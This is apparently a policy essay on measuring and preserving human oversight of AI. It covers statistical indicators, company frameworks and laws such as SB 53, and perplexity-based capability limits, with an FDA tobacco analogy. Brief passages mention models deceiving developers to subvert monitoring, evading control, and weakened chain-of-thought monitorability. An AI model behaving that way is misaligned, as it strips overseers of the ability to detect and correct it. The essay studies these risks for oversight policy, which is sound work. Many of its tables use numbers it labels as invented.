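Courts are public overseers with a fixed number of judges, and lawyers have already given them false material generated by AI. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm over a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers had been unable to find the decisions.

The number of such cases that come to light is a poor indicator, because it rises when lawyers file more inventions and also when courts check more carefully. A court could instead draw a random sample of filings, check every citation in them, and compare the result with what judges and opposing lawyers had noticed. With invented numbers:

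| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Filings with invented citations in a sample of 500 | 10 | 20 |
| Estimated filings with invented citations | 200 | 480 |
| Filings that judges or opponents caught | 60 | 96 |
| Share caught | 30% | 20% |
| Missed | 140 | 384 |

A newspaper that counted known cases would report a rise of 60 per cent, but the number that got past the court nearly tripled. The sample is too small to be confident of this, since ten cases in 500 are consistent with anything from about 100 to 360 such filings in the first year. A court could get a firmer estimate by pooling several years or checking more filings.

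Invented citations are also the easiest errors to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can look them up. A judge needs much longer to notice that a brief misdescribes real decisions. The effect would probably be worst when one side has no lawyer, because the court then has no opposing lawyer to check the other side's brief.

### Using a staggered release as an experiment

A developer that gives a model to some institutions before others creates a comparison group. Researchers can then subtract the change among institutions that are still waiting from the change among those that have the model. This is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that some hospitals get a model in January and others in July, and that testers plant the same kinds of error in both:

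| | Errors caught in December | Errors caught in June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with the model from January | 80% | 70% | −10 points |
| Hospitals still waiting | 78% | 75% | −3 points |
| Estimated effect of the model | | | −7 points |

An evaluator who made only a before-and-after comparison would attribute the whole 10-point drop to the model, although hospitals without it also dropped 3 points, perhaps because of a bad winter. The two groups can start at different levels, as long as both would have changed by the same amount without the model.

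This assumption is much more likely to hold if the people who go first are chosen at random. When people choose for themselves, the keenest usually go first. At the software company, early adopters of AI were far more productive than their colleagues even before they adopted it.

Using the first wave of hospitals as the comparison group for the second can hide most of the model's effect. Suppose the July hospitals drop from 75 to 65 per cent by December, losing 3 points to the background trend and 7 to the model. Meanwhile, the January hospitals drop from 70 to 62 per cent, losing 3 points to the trend and another 5 because their staff are still getting out of practice. Comparing the two gives (−10) − (−8) = −2 points, which misses 5 of the 7 points lost to the model. Only hospitals that have not yet received the model make a reliable comparison group, so a developer should keep a few waiting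 until the end of the study.

In the data that He and colleagues used, the estimated effect of AI depends heavily on the method. Pull requests per developer rose by 109 per cent in the raw figures. When the researchers compared developers who had adopted AI with colleagues who had not, they estimated an average effect of 42 per cent, which fell to 22 per cent once they allowed for whatever affected everyone in a given month. Two methods that used only developers who had not yet adopted AI as the comparison group gave 14 and 18 per cent, and neither result was statistically significant. The researchers think these two methods understate an effect that grows with use, but the raw figure still greatly overstates what AI did.

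Staggering works best when a developer sells a model to organisations under contract. It is harder with a public app, because staff at a hospital still waiting for access can open the app on their phones, and impossible with published weights. The method also misses damage that affects both groups equally. If AI-written appeals flood every tribunal in a country, including those that don't use the model, the damage appears in both groups, and subtracting one group's result from the other's removes it. A result of zero would mean only that having the model made no extra difference to the tribunals that used it. To detect shared damage, an assessor also needs the level of the indicator over time, or a comparison with a country that the model has not reached.

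### When AI makes overseers better

The inexperienced doctors in Norway found more polyps with AI than without it, but the experienced doctors showed no measurable improvement. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* describes consistent gains across trials, but also reports that doctors using AI removed 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, which may add costs and anxiety without preventing any cancer.

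How much an AI tool appears to help doctors depends on the baseline used for comparison. After doctors in Poland began using AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients with it and 22.4 per cent without it. Before they had any AI, the same doctors had found them in 28.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors working without it had already grown used to it.

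An assessment needs the net effect, which can be good for the people the institution serves while oversight of the AI gets worse. Suppose that reviewers alone decide 85 per cent of cases correctly, and that an AI adviser is right in 95 per cent. With the adviser, reviewers accept 98 per cent of its good advice and 60 per cent of its bad advice. In 10,000 cases:

| | Reviewers alone | Reviewers with AI |
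|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions in total | 1,500 | 490 |
| Wrong decisions in the 500 cases where the AI is wrong | 75 | 300 |

The reviewers make about a third as many wrong decisions with the AI, and on those numbers most patients would want them to use it. However, they correct only 40 per cent of the AI's mistakes, and they would have decided 85 per cent of those same cases correctly without it. That is tolerable if the mistakes are scattered and minor, but much more dangerous if they share a cause, such as a faulty update that reaches every hospital on the same day, because the reviewers are then the last protection against it.

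An assessor should ask for figures on how well reviewers did without AI before the release, and how well they do with it, when it is wrong, and when it is switched off. Automated code review should be measured the same way. It may catch mistakes that tired people miss, but the company has recorded only how many changes it covered.

### Indicators that nobody yet collects

The most important gap in measurement is at the AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues reviewed the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish about automated research and found that none measures whether staff understand the work. The closest is how often people have to intervene in an agent's work, but this doesn't distinguish an engineer who understood the fault from one who kept asking for another attempt until the program ran. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely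 look at raw code anymore".

Their remedy is a comprehension audit. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and questions the people responsible for it, who may not use AI during the interview. They must show that they thoroughly understand the design and how the code behaves, but needn't explain what goes on inside the model, since nobody fully can. If they fail, they stop work on that piece until they have fixed the problem. The share of teams that pass would be a good indicator of understanding. The audit is still only a proposal. Staff could cram for the interview, so auditors should give little notice.

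There is hardly any regular measurement in the professions either. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI and found only the Polish study. Hospitals could run short tests without AI every few months, much as airlines test pilots in simulators, but there seems to be no published series of such tests for radiologists, judges or caseworkers.

No developer or regulator appears to publish how often staff objected to a release or deployment, how many of those objections later proved justified, and how long each took to change anything. Incident reports describe single cases, usually after something has gone wrong, so they can't show whether warnings normally work. Public bodies also lack a measure of their independence, but a regulator could record how much of the evidence for each decision about a model came from the model's developer.

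Some of these figures can be collected later, but one measurement has to be taken before the release, because nobody can go back afterward and test people as they were before they used the model.

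## Thresholds in company frameworks and AI laws

An indicator can show that oversight is declining, but not how much decline is too much. Somebody has to set a threshold, which is a stated level of capability, risk or damage at which a company must restrict, delay or refuse a release. Three kinds are now in use. AI companies mostly base theirs on what a model can do, and American state laws base theirs on the size of the harm. Regulators of chemical plants and other dangerous sites also limit how likely a harm of a given size may be.

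These thresholds were written with sudden disasters in mind. To check whether a threshold also covers slow damage, an assessor can apply it to the case of radiologists who, over several years of working with a reliable model, go from catching 90 per cent of its mistakes to catching 50 per cent.

### What the model can do

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the risks the company tracks to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. According to Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, the framework defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

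| Criterion | What it requires | Gradual loss of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can trace a path from the capability to severe harm | Passes |
| Measurable | Tests of the model closely track the potential for harm | Mostly fails, because the decline is in people |
| Severe | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Fails, unless the company counts later disasters that better oversight would have stopped |
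| Net new | Nobody could do the same harm, at that scale or cost, without frontier AI | Unclear, because older software also made people complacent, though in fewer professions at once |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can undo it | Fails at first, but may pass later |

A slow harm can meet the last criterion if nobody can undo it. But a hospital can retrain its radiologists as long as some experienced ones remain to teach them, so the loss of skill would not meet the criterion until those teachers had gone too. A company that followed the criterion strictly would start to track the risk at about the time safeguards could no longer prevent the harm.

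There is a reasonable case for the criteria, because a company has to prepare in advance for a sudden or permanent disaster, whereas people can notice a slow harm and respond to it. But that argument holds only if somebody measures the slow harm, and almost nobody tests, for example, how well radiologists perform without AI.

Under these criteria, OpenAI tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. An internal group reviews the safeguards, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. The category closest to human oversight, "Undermining Safeguards", is only a subject for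 research and has no threshold.

Much of the framework dates from 2023, according to the Free Press Journal. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August, but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July and divided the work among other teams. But the company still uses the old levels, and its recent models have reached several of them.

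In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every step. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, are both at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. In one internal test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, against 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Neither new model broke into a fully protected target, so the rating still involves judgement about what "well-protected" means.

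GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches High for self-improvement. Under the 2025 framework, this means the model helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against their work in 2024. This threshold matters for oversight because faster research can leave outsiders less time to study the next model. However, the precautions that Infobae lists are all inside OpenAI and give regulators no extra time. Before using the model more widely, the company evaluated its behaviour, better isolated its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

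The timing of a review also affects what a capability threshold can prevent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to outside customers. This is better than a single check at launch, which would come too late to prevent harm from internal use.

Even a precise threshold is hard to apply when the measurement is poor. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR took her colleagues' report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". But a limit of twice the old rate lies well inside that range, so we can't tell from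 the estimate alone whether the company has crossed it.

The usual remedy is to leave a safety margin by acting before the best estimate reaches the limit. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) recommend margins wide enough to allow for uncertainty. They also want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds, since a company that profits from a release has an interest in how much risk counts as tolerable. Their white paper proposes thresholds for eight categories of risk, which include deception, manipulation and socio-economic disruption but not human oversight.

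### How large a harm must be

California's SB 53 defines its threshold by the size of the damage. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

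- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed it in 2025 with a threshold of 100 people or $1 billion. Amendments in 2026 aligned the definition with California's and lowered the first figure to 50 people, though some summaries still give the older number. A federal threshold may follow. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has drafted a bill and that Amodei has named five elements he thinks any effective law needs.

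The radiologist example shows how a large harm can stay below the California threshold. As the radiologists' performance declines, another 4,000 mistakes reach patients in every million scans. If 2 per cent of those mistakes lead to a death or serious injury, 80 people are killed or seriously injured, which is more than the law requires. But each patient is a separate incident, so no incident has more than one victim. The model has also done none of the three things on the law's list, because misreading a scan is neither an attack nor a crime.

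One provision in SB 53 comes close to protecting oversight for its own sake. The law requires developers to report several kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state, one of which need not involve injury. This kind covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It would apply to a model hiding its actions from a monitor, but not to staff who had stopped reading what the monitor sent them.

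### How likely a harm may be

Safety engineers often describe the danger from an industrial site with a societal-risk curve, also called an F–N curve. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives F, the expected yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and reject a site whose curve rises above it.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive published one point on such a limit in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency at a single major site is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. Below that level the operator still has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Analysts often extend the point into a line by keeping the product of F and N constant:

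F × N = 50 ÷ 5,000 = 0.01

On that line, the limit for accidents killing at least 500 people is 1 in 50,000 a year.

SB 53 uses almost the same number of people as the British criterion but also counts serious injuries, and it sets no frequency. Suppose one model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 50 people, and another has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. The first is 50 times over the British limit and the second is 200 times under it. Under SB 53, whether either risk is covered depends on what counts as "material". A cautious developer might report both risks, and a less cautious one might argue that neither qualifies.

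A limit on likelihood is also the only one of the three kinds that can register a loss of oversight before a disaster happens. Imagine an agent that helps to run a chemical plant. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it makes a mistake that will kill 50 people unless the human operators catch it. The frequency of such accidents is then:

F = 1/1,000 × share of such mistakes that the operators miss

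| Share the operators catch | Frequency of the accident | Compared with the limit of 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 a year | Half the limit |
| 80% | 1 in 5,000 a year | At the limit |
| 70% | about 1 in 3,300 a year | One and a half times the limit |

The agent is the same in every row. If operators become less attentive because the agent is reliable, and catch 70 per cent of its mistakes instead of 90, a tolerable site becomes intolerable.

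The figure of 1 in 1,000 is invented, and nobody has a good way to replace it. Chemical engineers have decades of records of failed pumps and valves, but no such records exist for AI agents, and a few hundred test runs can't rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent. The British limit also applies to one site at a time. If 20 AI developers each operated exactly at that limit, the chance of at least one such disaster in a year would be about 1 in 250, so a regulator would have to decide whether to apply the limit to each model or to the whole industry.

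### Society as a whole in European law

The EU's AI Act covers a much wider range of harms. It defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with a significant effect on the European market. That effect can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶.

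A decline among radiologists across Europe fits most of this definition, since it harms public health and spreads through every hospital that buys the product. A developer's best reply would be that the risk isn't specific to the most capable models, because doctors also defer to simpler ones. An assessor could answer with evidence that people defer more to stronger models, or that they defer to them on tasks weaker models can't do.

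In practice, developers work from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories must always assess four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

For each risk, the developer must define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must also add a safety margin to account for the limits of its tests and safeguards, and may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable.

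None of the four named risks fits the radiologists' case well. The Code treats loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but a hospital can still switch off the model that reads its scans. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what people believe or do, whereas the radiologists have learned from experience that the model is usually right.

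Signatories to the Code must also look for systemic risks beyond the four it lists. Under the Code, speed can make a risk more serious, but a risk does not have to develop quickly to count. Gradual damage to oversight can therefore be covered, but only if the developer decides to include it.

### Risks that no framework owns

Companies name few such risks on their own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted every competitor's best practices would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could raise their scores considerably with methods already in use.

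Two of the areas where companies scored lowest matter most for slow damage. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks nobody had identified before. The scores measure companies' written promises, which may differ from what they do, and several frameworks have changed since. But written promises now have legal weight, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Since a vague promise is difficult to break, the rule also gives companies a reason to keep their wording vague.

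In an essay in Future of Being Human, Andrew Maynard calls neglected dangers "orphan risks". He compared documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and found that a risk tends to remain in a company's framework if the company can measure it, it is severe, others can audit it, and managing it does little harm to the company's competitive position.

Maynard's main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, tracked it on a graded scale alongside cybersecurity and weapons. OpenAI dropped it from the April 2025 version, saying it did not fit the new criteria, and left it to usage policies and misuse investigations. In May 2026 much the same risk returned as "harmful manipulation" in the separate Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law. Maynard sees little sign that the danger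 had suddenly grown in between; the change was that regulators were now helping to decide which risks were listed.

OpenAI could fairly reply that it never stopped dealing with persuasion, and that a threshold without a good test behind it would be only symbolic. Its new document describes the work on manipulation as exploratory. Still, the episode is good evidence that we can infer little about a risk's importance from its absence from a company's framework. Human oversight in hospitals and courts is even less likely to pass Maynard's filters than persuasion was, because the evidence is in institutions that the developer doesn't run.

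### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability relative to people

On 30 November 2026, in a post that Anews attributes to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The company argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would require monitorability, and developers would locate the thresholds partly by perplexity.

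Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage it has not seen before and, at each step, assigns a probability to every possible next token. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The logarithms add up to −3.22, so the log-perplexity is about 0.80 and the perplexity, where lower is better, is about 2.24. On average, the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 2.24 equally likely tokens.

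OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using this measure for shared limits eight days earlier. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that progress in AI comes mainly from training better predictors, and he published OpenAI's scores to start the comparison. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measured them on a fixed sample of company code kept out of the training data. The log-perplexities below are from Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

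| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 and productive written reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

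Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He does not claim to know what abilities a model in the lowest range would have, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

The most serious objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki concedes this and notes that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's own curve shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of the progress of those years. Mowshowitz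 also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. He doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its sample was small.

Comparing models from different companies is difficult too. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss (the sum of −ln p over all the tokens) of 80. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and about 0.62, so the second seems to be far beyond a limit that the first has not reached. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard, and dividing the total loss by the number of characters would indeed remove the difference. But the companies would also have to agree on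 which text to use, since a model trained on more code will do better on code.

In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could deliberately worsen its score while hardly reducing the abilities it cares about. He would rather cap computing power or delay deployment, because companies that only stop short of a score keep accumulating better methods. Davidmanheim thinks that perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a rule limited to pretraining is not enough. The proposal is also not yet specific enough to enforce. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) says Reuters found that the proposal did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it, or who would check.

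Anthropic responded by publishing its own curve on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the measure an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete regime would need to mitigate. Cotra, at METR, welcomed perplexity as a natural quantity to track.

The best argument for using perplexity in thresholds is about monitoring more than intelligence. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. If that holds, falling perplexity is an early warning that monitors will soon have less reasoning to read, so it makes sense to pair a limit on perplexity with a condition on monitorability.

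That would still protect only one part of oversight. Perplexity also does not measure anything about people, although OpenAI wants the limits to be relative to people and expects them to rise as human capabilities grow. By the same logic, the limits should fall if people lose the ability to check an AI's work, and no measurement of a model can detect that loss.

### A threshold on an oversight indicator

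Stelling and colleagues describe a structure that could fill the gap. A good framework pairs a measure of risk with a measure of control. If the risk reaches a set level, the control must also reach a set level, or the company pauses. The control need not be software. For the chemical plant, the rule could be that if an agent can change conditions there without asking, the operators must catch at least 80 per cent of the serious mistakes that testers introduce in drills.

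The figure of 80 per cent comes from the British limit on accidents, and it needs a margin. In a drill with 400 planted mistakes, operators have to catch a little over 83 per cent before an assessor can be about 95 per cent confident that their true rate is at least 80. If the rate has been falling by 4 points a year and a response takes six months, it will drop another 2 points in the meantime. The developer should therefore act at about 85 per cent. It could supply the agent to a few plants first and agree on the consequences in advance:

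| Share of planted mistakes caught | What the developer does | What the plants do |
|---|---|---|
| 85% or more | May supply more plants | Repeat the drill every three months |
| 80 to 85% | Supplies no new plants | Find the cause and retrain operators |
| Below 80% | Limits the agent to giving advice | Return to the old method until operators pass |

This works only while the developer can still change or withdraw the agent. Before publishing weights, the developer would need evidence from a long trial that operators stay above 85 per cent. The drills must also contain mistakes like those the agent makes, and change often enough that operators don't learn to recognise them.

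Every other component of oversight needs its own limit. Operators who catch 95 per cent of mistakes help little if managers ignore their requests to stop the plant. A second rule might therefore require managers to act on at least 90 per cent of justified requests within an hour.

The 80 per cent limit depends on a guess that the agent makes a deadly mistake once in 1,000 years. If it makes one every 500 years, the operators have to catch 90 per cent. If the agent improves to once in 2,000 years, they need to catch only 60 per cent, and a developer could keep relaxing the rule as models improve until nobody at the plant could run it unaided. This may be acceptable to someone who cares only about accidents at that plant. An assessor who also wants to protect people's ability to correct AI should add a minimum standard for operators, based on how well they did before the agent arrived, that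 stays the same however good the agent becomes.

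## Population-level tests for approving products: tobacco and farm antibiotics

A minimum standard for operators protects oversight at one chemical plant, but a widely used model can also harm people who never use it. Most product rules give such people little weight. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews an ordinary medicine, it mainly weighs the benefits and risks for the patients who take it. It considers the wider public only in certain cases, such as when people might misuse a controlled drug, according to *FDA proposes using a public-health lens when considering new product approvals* by CSPI, an American consumer group.

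FDA is much stricter about new tobacco products and antibiotics for farm animals. It applies population-level tests to both, judging a product by its effect on a whole population and not only on its users. The applications of these tests to AI in this section are original illustrations, not FDA's.

### Quitting weighed against starting

A company needs FDA's permission to sell a new tobacco product in the United States. To get it, the company must show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", according to FDA's *Technical Project Lead (TPL) Review of PMTAs* (2025), which covers applications from the e-cigarette maker Juul. FDA must refuse if the company doesn't show this, so an application with too little evidence fails even if nobody has proved that the product is harmful.

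The law requires FDA to consider the population as a whole, both users and non-users, including how likely users are to stop using tobacco products and how likely non-users are to start. FDA interprets this test as requiring a net benefit. For e-cigarettes, that mostly means weighing the adult smokers who switch completely, or smoke much less, against the young people who take up nicotine.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that smoking shortens a life by ten years on average and vaping by one. A smoker who switches to vaping gains nine years, and a non-user who starts vaping loses one. A company wants to sell a fruit-flavoured e-cigarette but could sell a tobacco-flavoured one instead.

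| | Tobacco flavour | Fruit flavour |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who switch | 18,000 | 20,000 |
| Years of life gained | 162,000 | 180,000 |
| Non-users who start | 30,000 | 200,000 |
| Years of life lost | 30,000 | 200,000 |
| Net effect in years | +132,000 | −20,000 |

The fruit flavour helps every smoker who switches to it, but fails because it attracts ten new users for each of them.

If limits on advertising cut the number of new users to 100,000, the fruit flavour would have a net benefit of 80,000 years, but FDA would probably still refuse it. The agency compares flavoured e-cigarettes with tobacco-flavoured ones, which offer smokers the same kind of benefit and appeal less to the young. It looks for an added benefit that outweighs the added risk. Compared with the tobacco flavour, the fruit flavour's extra 2,000 switchers would gain 18,000 years, while its extra 70,000 new users would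 lose 70,000.

A real calculation would also have to account for people who both vape and smoke. The FDA notes that their levels of some toxic substances have generally been no lower than those of people who only smoke, although levels did fall in a Juul study whose participants halved their smoking.

### Five years of reviewing Juul

According to National Law Review's *FDA Authorizes JUUL Labs ENDS Products for U.S. Market* (2025), Juul's products had been on sale since 2015 because FDA was holding off enforcement against e-cigarettes whose makers applied in time. Juul applied in July 2020 and, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Authorizes Juul E-Cigarettes in Tobacco and Menthol Flavors*, submitted more than 110 studies.

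FDA refused the application in June 2022 because Juul "lacked sufficient evidence", as quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Durbin (2025). Twelve days later, FDA suspended the refusal so it could review the decision. It withdrew the refusal in June 2024, asked Juul for more information, and in July 2025 approved the device with tobacco and menthol pods, subject to limits on marketing.

The main evidence of benefit came from a two-year study of smokers who used Juul. An estimated 38 to 52 per cent of them switched from cigarettes, whereas 5 to 6 per cent of smokers quit unaided and 8 to 9 per cent quit with nicotine replacement such as gum. This comparison probably overstates Juul's benefit, since the study was observational and smokers who choose to buy an e-cigarette may be unusually keen to give up cigarettes. In a randomised trial, only about 18 per cent of those who used the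 tobacco-flavoured product switched completely. That is still well above the rates for quitting unaided or with nicotine replacement, though people who switch to Juul are still using nicotine.

Menthol had to pass the stricter comparison with tobacco flavour. Smokers who used menthol Juul were 11 to 15 per cent more likely to switch than those who used the tobacco flavour. FDA weighed this benefit against use by young people. In 2024, 15.1 per cent of young people who vaped flavoured products used menthol. About one in eight young e-cigarette users had used a Juul product in the previous month, and 3.2 per cent named Juul as their usual brand. FDA concluded that the added benefit to smokers outweighed the added risk to the young.

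Juul also modelled the whole population up to 2100. It estimated that e-cigarettes of all brands would prevent 2.5 million premature deaths. Assuming a market share of 35 to 50 per cent, it claimed between 875,000 and 1.25 million of these for its own products. FDA found that market share implausible, because Juul's share had fallen to 17.8 per cent by 2024. At that share, the same method gives 445,000 deaths prevented. FDA also thought some of the model's other inputs favoured e-cigarettes, but it accepted the result as informative "although likely overestimated".

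Critics gave more weight than FDA did to the company's past. The Prevent Cancer Foundation's *In a setback for youth prevention, FDA authorizes Juul* argues that Juul played a central role in the surge of youth vaping, in which e-cigarette use among high school students more than doubled from 2017 to 2019. FDA relied on recent figures, in which Juul is much less popular with young people. That is reasonable for a test about future use, but Juul could become popular again. FDA observes that young people move to other products when their favourites disappear.

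Much of FDA's evidence existed only because Juul was already on the market. Years of sales showed who bought the product and who gave up smoking, but the public bore the risk while those data accumulated. A regulator of AI would face the same difficulty, which is one reason to release a model to a few institutions first.

### What the Supreme Court decided

In 2021, the FDA refused more than a million applications to sell flavoured e-cigarettes. Some of the manufacturers sued, and a federal appeals court agreed that the FDA had judged the applications by criteria that didn't match its earlier guidance, which the court called a "surprise switcheroo" (Wiggin and Dana, *Supreme Court Update*, 2025).

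The Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside on 2 April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, the Court held that the appeals court was wrong to treat the refusals as arbitrary. The law lets FDA rely on either well-controlled investigations or other valid scientific evidence. According to the Federalist Society, FDA's guidance had not required randomised trials or long-term studies, and the Court found the refusals consistent with that guidance.

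The Supreme Court sent back to the appeals court the question of whether it mattered that FDA had not considered the manufacturers' marketing plans, which described how they would keep the products away from young people. It held that the appeals court had used the wrong standard to decide this. The Washington Legal Foundation supported the manufacturers, and its *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025) notes that FDA had refused other companies after reading plans that were materially the same.

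The case was about whether FDA had treated applicants lawfully, so the ruling is not evidence of how harmful their products were. The case does show how a population-level test can end up in court. To avoid the same dispute, an AI regulator would publish in advance what evidence it expects and read every developer's proposed safeguards, even if similar ones had failed before.

### Applying the tobacco test to a model

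For a model release, the parts of the tobacco test might correspond to the following:

| Tobacco | AI model |
|---|---|
| Users | People and organisations that use the model |
| Non-users | Patients, litigants and others who depend on human oversight but don't use the model |
| Starting | Reviewers who used to check work themselves begin to accept the model's output unchecked |
| Quitting or switching | Organisations replace a model that is harder to oversee, or reviewers start checking again |
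| Tobacco-flavoured product | The same model without the feature most likely to weaken oversight |

Suppose that 40 hospitals replace an older scan-reading model with a new one that explains itself better. Their radiologists had caught 60 per cent of planted errors and now catch 75 per cent. Another 100 hospitals, which had never used such a model, adopt the new one, and their radiologists' rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent. If every hospital counts equally:

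average change = (40 × 15 − 100 × 10) ÷ 140 ≈ −2.9 points

The developer could truthfully advertise that oversight had improved at all 40 hospitals that switched from the older model, even though it had worsened overall across the 140 hospitals. A study of only those 40 would not detect that decline.

Like smokers who take up vaping but keep smoking, a hospital that keeps its old model running alongside the new one may gain much less than if it switched completely.

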